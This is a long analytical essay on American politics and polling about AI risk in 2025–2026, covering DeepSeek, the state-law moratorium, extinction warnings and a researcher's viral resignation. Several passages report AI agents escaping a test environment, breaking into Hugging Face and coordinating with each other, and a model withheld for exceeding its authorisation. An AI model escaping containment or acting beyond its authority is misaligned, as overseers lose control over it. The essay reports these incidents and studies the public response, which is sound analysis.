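| 11 February | Vance's speech in Paris | Perhaps some of its emphasis |
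| 14 February | Britain renames its institute | No clear sign |

The advertisement came from Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the American military. Trump's order had already called for the action plan that his administration published in July 2025. According to The Hill, the plan says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and must win, as it did in the space race.

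DeepSeek gave people who already believed in a race with China a vivid example. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO", though Trump had rescinded it on the day R1 was released. According to Mintz, lawmakers and technology companies called for stronger controls on chip exports and for tariffs on imported chips.

The makers of the other Chinese models released that month also claimed to have matched OpenAI's o1 model on important tests, but none of those models became a household name. Chinese progress alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the alarm. DeepSeek's free app and the crash in Nvidia's shares probably made the difference, because they gave people who don't read technical papers something to talk about.

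The change of president explains the turn against regulating AI better than the race with China does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) claimed that Washington's "scant interest" in regulation could "all be traced to China", but it also says that Biden and Trump both believed the United States had to stay ahead. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that several of the main policies began under Biden. Yet Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The two administrations also disagreed about what winning meant. Biden's officials tried to keep advanced chips out of China, while Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology and thought it better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to make its own.

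### From "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact"

The names of the international AI summits suggest that their focus moved steadily away from danger. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the May 2024 meeting in Seoul was called the AI Seoul Summit. France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

Each host chose a name for the meeting that suited its aims. France wanted investment, and President Macron announced a great deal of it at the Paris summit. India wanted AI to serve development. Neither aim requires a race with China, and China signed the Paris declaration. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, the French summit's special envoys, later contributed to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection that argues against treating AI as a contest between two superpowers.

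When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the government said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and help with making chemical or biological weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute thus kept catastrophic risks on its agenda but dropped some of the everyday harms that critics of the 2023 letters had wanted governments to take seriously. The timing suggests that ministers wanted to please Washington, but they had probably prepared the change before they heard Vance speak.

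### The argument for racing, and the reply

People who see AI development as a race argue that the leading country will gain military and economic power and set the rules for everyone else, so a country that cares about safe or democratic AI should want to lead. The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, adds that European rules and many state laws would burden American developers and weaken the effort to stay ahead of China. It wanted Congress to impose a moratorium on excessive regulation. The Hill reported that outside observers generally agreed with the Trump administration that the race was real and important.

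Lawfare replies that the race metaphor fails because AI has no finish line and knowledge leaks. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. If rivals learn from whoever is in front, speeding up may help them keep up instead of widening the gap. DeepSeek's use of Silicon Valley's research supports this. But a leader could respond to leaks by keeping more secrets, and a temporary lead might still matter in a war.

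Transformer doubts that China is running the same race. China's main AI plan doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence, and focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy. Chinese developers have also raised far less money than American ones. These facts are decent evidence of Beijing's public priorities, but weaker evidence of what Chinese companies can do, since R1 caused alarm by needing so little money. DeepSeek's chief executive says he wants to build human-level AI.

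A bigger worry is that describing AI development as a race could create one, since a country that hears its rival announce a race for dominance has good reason to speed up. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of Trump's action plan had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### Officials changed their language, but did the public?

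By January 2026 the race had become a stock phrase in Congress. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, worried that the phrase was already losing its impact. In May 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release. An article on the website of the Office of Senator Banks (2026) describes the order as an apparent shift away from his hands-off approach. In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI.

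There is much less evidence that the public changed its mind in early 2025. Concern about losing control of AI was about as common in 2025 polls as in 2023 polls. The CBS News poll in which most Americans wanted to outpace China dates from September 2026, so it can't show whether they already wanted this before DeepSeek.

The App Store chart is another reason to doubt that ordinary Americans saw R1 the way politicians in Washington did. While those politicians were discussing how to beat China, a Chinese chatbot became the most downloaded free app in the country.

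## The return of public concern in 2025

Early on 1 July 2025, five months after DeepSeek alarmed Washington, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium had argued that American companies couldn't stay ahead of China while following dozens of different state rules. Senators opposed it for many reasons, and the public also had many complaints about AI that year. Some people feared superintelligence, while others worried about their jobs, children or electricity bills.

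### The moratorium vote

The moratorium was the top priority of technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and White House advisers backed it too. The Markup (2025) reports that the Republicans who opposed it worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Axios (2025) adds that some feared losing grants for internet access. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and neither these objections nor the Republicans' were about extinction.

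The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed on a weaker version with its sponsor, Ted Cruz, but then abandoned the deal. Once the moratorium was sure to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it.

### Superintelligence

*AI 2027*, published in April by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. In one of its two endings, the systems kill everyone. The group counted almost a million visitors to the story's website within weeks. Vice-President Vance later indicated in an interview that he had read the story.

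A video about the scenario reached far more people. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that wants more people to work on AI risk, had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views and got 8.9 million by December. Viewers watched for about nine and a half minutes on average, so each view represents more attention than a view of a post on X. But the charity says it lacks good data on who watched or whether the video changed anyone's behavior. Some commenters disliked the story's emphasis on a contest between the United States and China, which suggests that even a warning about extinction can reinforce the view of AI development as a race.

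The forecasters predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, partly because climate change, which worries many people, had just scored 1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September. According to Astral Codex Ten, MIRI, where both authors work, thought the public was tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one. The book reached seventh place on the New York Times bestseller list for print and electronic nonfiction, which ranks books by weekly sales and doesn't measure how many people read them. The book's website lists coverage by NPR, the BBC and War Room, the show of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

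On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Nolan (2025) covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. Besides those named in the headline, the signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, several evangelical leaders and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015, roughly four times as many as its 2023 pause letter received.

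The institute published a poll alongside the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5% supported the current, unregulated development of AI, but the other 95% presumably included people who were unsure and people who wanted only light rules, so Tegmark's claim goes too far. A better figure is the 64% who said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

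### Jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in an interview that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That August, 71% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they feared permanent job losses from AI (Rogelberg, 2026). *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts on 28 October. The announcement came more than two months after the poll, so it can't explain the poll's result.

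People can fear for their jobs whether or not AI has caused layoffs yet. Employers had cited AI for 48,414 job cuts by the end of October, 31,039 of them in that month, according to a report quoted in *What's really going on with AI and jobs?*. But employers choose which reason to give, and Amazon later attributed its cuts to reducing bureaucracy. Morgan Frank, who studies unemployment risk, told The Star (2025) that he found no discernible change for computer and mathematical occupations around the launch of ChatGPT.

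Some accounts of that autumn claim that Amazon's layoffs caused a 233% increase in searches about AI and job loss. Agile Brand Guide's *Enterprise AI*, for example, calls the increase a "delayed but potent public response". The figure comes from a study by Cybernews, a news site about computer security, and nexos.ai, which sells AI tools to businesses. Mulcrone explains in *Why Is Anxiety About AI Tools Outpacing Enthusiasm?* that the two organizations sorted American Google searches from January to October 2025 into five categories of worry.

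PropertyCasualty360 (2025) places the 233% rise in the week of 19 October, which ended three days before Amazon's announcement, too early for the announcement to explain it. Rumours of the cuts might have contributed, but so might other news that week. According to *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025), the New York Times reported that Amazon hoped to replace more than half a million jobs with robots. The Statement on Superintelligence came out a day or so later. Job loss also had the lowest average score of the five categories, so a large percentage rise may represent few searches.

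The study's other big finding is also doubtful. Between the weeks of 25 May and 22 June, searches about regulation rose 256% and searches about privacy rose 325%. The researchers cited the debate over the moratorium and a new Texas law. But that period includes the suspicious jump in Google's figures on 5 June, and whatever caused it may have affected these searches too. One of the study's search phrases was also "is AI legal", which a student might type before using a chatbot for homework.

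### Children and chatbots

In late August 2025 Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to their son's suicide. In September the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. A few days later, on 16 September, Raine's father and other bereaved parents testified to a Senate subcommittee. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book the same day. In October Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors.

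A similar lawsuit had much less effect in October 2024, when a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The suit made national news, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the Raine case. One likely reason is that far more families used ChatGPT than had heard of Character.AI. Another is that by the second lawsuit, reporters and senators could describe a pattern.

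### Data centres and electricity bills

Data centres use so much electricity that a utility may have to build new power stations and lines to supply them. If the utility spreads the cost over all its customers, a household that never uses AI can pay for part of this construction. Bills also rise because of fuel prices, storms and old equipment, so customers usually can't tell how much of an increase comes from data centres.

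People could oppose a particular data centre without having an opinion about superintelligence. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected plans to bring a huge data centre into the city. In November voters in Georgia replaced two Republican utility regulators with Democrats after a campaign about electricity bills and data centres. Many opponents also complained about water, noise or the loss of farmland.

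### How the groups came together

The moratorium, a general ban on state AI laws, gave these groups a reason to cooperate because it would have blocked laws on deepfakes, children's chatbots and catastrophic risk alike. Supporters of these laws could oppose the ban together without agreeing on which harm mattered most. CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025) reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of the most right-wing members of the House, threatened to vote against Trump's whole bill over the moratorium, and that the progressive group Public Citizen celebrated the moratorium's defeat.

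The Statement on Superintelligence was similarly open to people with different fears, because it doesn't specify what harm superintelligence would do. The press release lists economic displacement first and extinction last. One signatory, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, complained of AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertising.

State politicians acted on several of these worries. In September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Gavin Newsom signed a milder law on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Two weeks later he signed a law on companion chatbots. In Washington, the office of a North Carolina Democrat published a report in December on job cuts linked to AI (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2025).

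The industry raised a lot of money to oppose such laws. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates friendly to AI companies, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up committees of its own. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored a bill on catastrophic risk. Two former congressmen, one from each party, responded with a rival network called Public First. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

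The Future of Life Institute called this a "political realignment". Voters of both parties shared the worry, and Travis M. found in *What's scaring people about AI?* that political views had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. But by September 2026 liberals were far more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity, so agreement about the companies may have lasted longer than agreement about extinction.

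### The three checks

| Proposed driver | Did it come first? | Did people notice it in particular? | Similar events |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Yes, before the other 2025 events | Yes; millions watched the video | Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, started no wave |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | No; the moratorium and the Raine lawsuit came earlier | Yes; it was a best-seller | *Human Compatible* in 2019 started no wave |
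| Statement on Superintelligence | No; most of the other events came earlier | Partly; job news came the same week | The Asilomar principles of 2017 started no wave |
| Amodei's forecast | Yes, before the August poll | Hard to separate from a weak job market | Many earlier forecasts of mass unemployment |
| Amazon's layoffs | No, for the poll and the searches | Yes, as a story about jobs | Large technology layoffs in 2022 and 2023 |
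| Raine lawsuit | Yes, before the hearing | Yes; searches for "AI regulation" rose | The Florida lawsuit of 2024 |
| Data centres | Yes, before the local votes | Yes, mostly over bills and land | Other large building projects also meet local opposition |
| Moratorium | Yes, before the coalition won in July | Yes, among politicians and campaigners | No close match |

The Raine lawsuit best explains the return of public concern in 2025, although the Florida case shows that a lawsuit of this kind isn't enough by itself to cause it. The moratorium explains well why organised groups worked together, but most voters had probably never heard of it.

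### What moved the general public

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, before most of these events, and half said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A year later, after the lawsuit, the book, the statement and the layoffs, the figure had barely changed, at 52% (Pew Research Center, 2026). General concern had risen mostly between 2021 and 2023 and stayed high. The revival in 2025 was therefore mainly in political pressure and attention to particular harms.

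Adults under 30 were the only group whose concern was still rising in 2026. They had the most to lose from a shortage of entry-level jobs, and many had seen chatbots change their schools and universities. These experiences could explain the rise, but young people may also have watched more videos about AI takeover.

The reasons people give for worrying about AI rarely resemble the scenario in *AI 2027*. Mulcrone reports that when Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why, the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections, which they could have noticed at work or at home. Makridis found in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that workers who often used AI were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their jobs within five years. This may be partly because AI is most useful in the jobs it could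 most easily replace.

Personal experience can't be the whole explanation either. In the Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, 24% of American workers called AI a direct threat to their own career, but 42% called it a threat to jobs more broadly. Travis M. found that only 2.4% of participants worried more about themselves than about society. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that just 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, though they are familiar with AI. Much of the worry therefore seems to come from what people hear about others, such as the Raines.

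The books and reports about extinction probably mattered more to a small number of influential people. Glenn Beck interviewed Kokotajlo in the spring of 2025 and signed the Statement on Superintelligence that October. He may already have been worried about AI, but he had an audience of millions that MIRI could not have reached by itself.

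## The alarm of September 2026 and the months around it

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after seven months of unusually alarming news about AI. None of that news had set off a wave of fear about extinction, though some of it came from people far better known than he was.

### February to August

In February 2026 the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening". It opened by asking readers to think back to February 2020, just before the pandemic, according to Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times essay. That month the sceptical blogger Briggs conceded in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy* that Shumer's essay had millions of views, but thought the panic was mainly among elites. In April Anthropic restricted the release of a new model, Claude Mythos.

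In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in that month, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own AI tools had also carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The story was mostly about a security failure until 26 August, when it became stranger. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that day that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had been exchanging messages. Antena 3 calls the transcripts of agents talking to each other the most disturbing part of the summer. In *Some of All Fears*, the technology writer Sharp (2026) thought safety groups had arguably made the episode sound far too dramatic, since it did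 very little damage.

After the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing" the frontier of AI development. Lichtenberg reports that they included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI down. By September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, but it had not become a subject of everyday conversation.

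### 8 to 12 September

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, the Wall Street Journal reported Coxon's resignation. About 18 minutes later, he posted a thread of seven messages on X. In the first, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He made the claim about extinction in a later one. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, but only four months of that at Anthropic.

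Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI's goals in line with people's, agreed with him 83 minutes later. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes the rest of his post, in which he said the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence. It also quotes his colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. CNN interviewed Coxon that night.

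On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god," according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. On 10 September NBC interviewed two more researchers, Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who had recently left Google DeepMind. The same day two parents stopped Representative Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's field hockey game in New Jersey to ask what was going on. Hindustan Times reports that the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel, the actor Matt Damon and the singer Sheryl Crow also spoke up that week. By 11 September the celebrity-gossip site TMZ was running *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026).

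Not everyone was alarmed. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that the Pentagon had rejected the warning. That evening, an executive coach spoke to about a dozen company heads at a Bay Area event and found that none of them took the threat seriously.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind supported his call to slow down.

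### How far the thread travelled

Published counts suggest that Coxon's thread stopped spreading almost as abruptly as it started. It had more than 90 million views within 24 hours according to Kleine Zeitung, and more than 123 million according to *Follow the Power*, from the partisan newsletter amuseonx. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), gave 169 million on 13 September, and reports after 24 September still gave just over 170 million. At least half the views therefore came on the first day, and very few came after the first week. Most posts on X stop spreading quickly, so this doesn't show that people lost interest in the subject.

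The totals also overstate how many people read the claim about extinction on X. The site counts views of each message separately, and the totals almost certainly belong to the first message, which doesn't mention extinction. The one that mentions it had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it around 10 September, still roughly four times as many as Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI got in 2024.

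### The rest of September

On 15 September, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, were the main speakers at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Common Dreams also reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" on the most advanced AI and criticised President Trump for calling the danger a hoax.

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to the Associated Press' *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all*. Five days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was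 voluntary, as the Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

These events gave reporters something new to cover when Coxon's thread was old news. General news outlets were still covering ordinary people's fears on 28 September, when *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described a mother who read the warnings on her way home from dropping her children at school and suddenly stopped in the street.

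### Warnings that didn't spread as far

Coxon's message was much like earlier ones, so the differences between his warning and theirs are the best evidence about why it spread. The most useful comparisons are from the same summer:

| Warning | Had AI agents already broken out? | Was there a backlash against data centres? | How it differed from Coxon's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | No | No | He was far more eminent, and his warning was part of an earlier wave |
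| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | No | Barely | He complained mostly about the company's priorities |
| Matt Shumer's essay, February 2026 | No | Just becoming a majority view | He didn't work at a leading AI company |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | No | Just becoming a majority view | His warning was vaguer |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | It was cautiously worded, and nobody resigned |
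| Joe Benton leaves Anthropic, 2 September 2026 | Yes | Yes | He left on good terms |

Benton had led a safety research team and was arguably better qualified than Coxon to judge the danger. Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Benton announced his departure six days before Coxon did and wrote that Anthropic had been great to him. NBC put him on television only after Coxon's thread had spread, as the theory of media storms predicts for minor stories.

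### Why this one did

**Real incidents.** The Hugging Face break-in can't have caused the alarm by itself, because the July letter came after it and still drew attention only from people who already cared about AI. The break-in probably made readers more willing to believe Coxon's warning, because he could refer to an attack they had read about weeks before. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth break-in by its own models in the week he resigned, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

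Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for the company. But The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios this when his thread already had more than 115 million views. Giving up the shares could have helped the story last, but most people who saw the thread on the first night can't have known about it. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor.

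Coxon says he asked about ten people to share the thread on X. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, passed it on to his 50,000 followers within ten minutes. That was a good start for an account with almost no history, but even if all of those followers had looked, they would have made up less than 0.1% of the first day's views. People with quite different politics then took it up. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) lists the billionaire investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the left-wing commentator Krystal Ball among them.

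**Resentment of the industry.** By September a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 64% of respondents thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had moved to pause or restrict data centres. People who already disliked AI companies had little reason to give them the benefit of the doubt, but this was just as true in July, when the employees' letter came out.

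The midterm elections were eight weeks away, which may explain why American politicians reacted so fast. A senator cited the thread within 15 hours, and Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. But in the same two days, a former Treasury minister in Britain, which had no general election coming, called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Politicians also couldn't hope to gain from talking about the thread until voters had noticed it.

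Hubinger and Marks probably made more difference than any of the last three. A company can play down a former employee's claims, but these two still worked there, specialised in safety, and publicly confirmed the claims within hours. According to paddo, Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Leike and Sharma don't seem to have had such support inside their companies.

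The most likely explanation for the thread's reach is that Coxon was the first to combine a blunt claim about extinction, a resignation and immediate confirmation by senior colleagues, soon after AI agents had broken into a real company. This doesn't explain why he reached 170 million views rather than, say, 20 million. Part of the difference was probably luck, such as which accounts shared the thread first.

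### The critics

The objections were of two kinds. Some critics thought the alarm drew attention to the wrong thing, and others thought somebody had manufactured it.

On 14 September Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and "AI war machines" while executives get rich. Thomas Dekeyser, who studies the history of resistance to technology, had made a similar point a day earlier in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026). He also raised the old suspicion that talk of extinction helps AI companies attract investment.

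This theory fits September 2026 less well than it fits 2023. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning might complicate Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. According to Garfinkle, Altman cited safety when he ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI in 2026. There is also little sign that talk of extinction displaced talk of data centres, since voters rejected the centres in nearly every local contest that November. Lennard could reply that most press coverage in those weeks was still about hypothetical machines.

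In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology journalist Bode (2026) also blamed the press. He argued that news organisations funded by advertising had treated young engineers as experts on society, and had hardly mentioned that American regulators no longer function. He has a point about credentials, at least in Coxon's case. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. But Hubinger and Hinton are harder to dismiss this way. Bode also spent much of his article denying that software is about to become conscious, a claim Coxon and Hubinger hadn't made.

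The philosopher Carissa Véliz objected to the forecasts themselves. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), published on 21 September, she notes that one group of forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most people, while another gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. She concludes that "we are clueless". Part of the gap exists because the first figure covers the deaths of most people by 2200, while the second covers only extinction by 2100. Still, a number like Hubinger's fits easily into a headline, and most readers had no way to tell how he reached it.

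On 10 September, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon hadn't told people what to do. Coxon had offered little that ordinary people could act on, though he did urge researchers to call for different conditions, and Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* quotes him as suggesting that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

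### Was it a "psyop"?

On 9 September Musk wrote on X that Coxon's resignation looked like a set-up. He later called it a "psyop" (psychological operation), for want of a better term. Infobae notes that he offered no evidence and owns both X and a competitor of Anthropic. Three days later he supported Amodei's call to slow down.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, pointed to the Wall Street Journal's head start and asked what Coxon had revealed. Coxon had produced no secret document, and when WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." The newsletter amuseonx added that three of the first people to share the thread worked for groups campaigning on AI risk. At least one of those groups received money from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, but the newsletter conceded that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone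 to post. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) thought that Coxon's fear was sincere but that he belonged to an organised movement with a practised media strategy.

Coxon told CNN he had written the thread in advance with a friend and hoped it would go "a little bit viral". He told the Wall Street Journal on 10 September that he had consulted other people who had left AI companies, but that the decision to leave was his own. He also said nobody could manufacture a response like this.

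Coxon was less convincing about outside help. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises a 24 September investigation by the technology publication Pirate Wires. A Fox News host had asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, and he answered, "Not at all." Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had been helping to arrange his interviews, and said it had seen an email about booking him for 9 September. If this is accurate, his answer was misleading.

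So Coxon had help with publicity, and people who already shared his views were the first to spread the thread. That is ordinary campaigning, and it can't explain the size of the response. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* points out that if money could buy 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image. The same campaigners had also been trying for years to get this much attention.

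### October to early December

The AI industry was spending on politics well before Coxon resigned. Its political committee, Leading the Future, spent millions during 2026 opposing candidates who had tried to regulate the industry. In May, WIRED reported that marketing agencies working for the committee's sister organisation were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Voters could therefore hear a lot about AI during the midterm campaign without hearing about extinction. In November, hardly any of them gave AI as a reason for their vote.

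Specialists had plenty to discuss that month. On 26 November thezvi, a weekly newsletter for people who follow AI closely, reported that senators were calling for action and that an AI model had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. In the first week of December it covered a second essay by Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2", which set out five things that AI legislation should include. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, testified before Congress at about the same time. Both issues of the newsletter have a section on people who worry about AI killing everyone, but the newsletter is poor evidence of wider attention because it would have covered the subject just as thoroughly in a quiet month.

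In late November a different danger reached the general press. The fear was that AI could break the codes that protect bank accounts and private messages, which would be serious but wouldn't cause extinction. The Guardian reported that AI companies were sitting on a "bombshell" that might soon disrupt the security of banks and governments. TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* describes what followed. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency", and that week America's National Security Agency warned of a significant threat to information security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent company and others urged organisations to adopt new methods of encryption.

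Specialists and some politicians clearly stayed interested through early December. Most of the public was probably less interested in extinction by then than in the second week of September. The evidence for this decline is indirect, and weekly figures for searches and page views from October onwards would be a much better test. People were still reading alarming news about AI in December, but it was about passwords and banks rather than extinction.

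## What surveys and coded news show about priority and about which harms

In September 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried that AI might end humanity. When Gallup asked Americans that month to name the country's most important problem, about one in a hundred mentioned technology. These results give opposite impressions of whether alarm about AI reached the public, but both can be right, because the first kind of question measures concern and the second measures salience.

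### Worry when a pollster asks

YouGov has asked Americans the same question about extinction since 2023, so its polls are the best guide to how opinion has changed. Comparable figures over several years are rare, as Our World in Data notes. On 20 November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". If the published answers are in YouGov's usual order, 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, 43% in total. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman three days earlier, so AI was already getting heavy news coverage.

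YouGov found more concern later in 2025 than in March. By September 2026, concern had risen sharply among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, so the national figure must have risen too, unless moderates had become much less concerned. The polls are too far apart in time to show how much of the rise, if any, came from Coxon's post.

Reuters/Ipsos asked one question both shortly before and shortly after the post. In its poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A three-point difference between samples of about that size could easily be chance, and the question wasn't about extinction. But 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some were probably exaggerating, though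 even half that share would be a big audience for a story about AI policy.

The most alarming answers came from an online poll of 2,064 American adults that Public First, a London research firm, ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Public First found similar levels of worry in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across all six countries, between 55% and 65% chose one of those three answers, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). An average of 12% chose "almost certainly", compared with 17% of Americans.

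The 17% is hard to take literally. If one adult in six expected AI to kill everyone, far more than 1% would have given AI as a reason for their vote that November. Some people probably pick the strongest answer to show that they dislike AI, and others click through online surveys without much thought.

### Why 63% and 73% are not a trend

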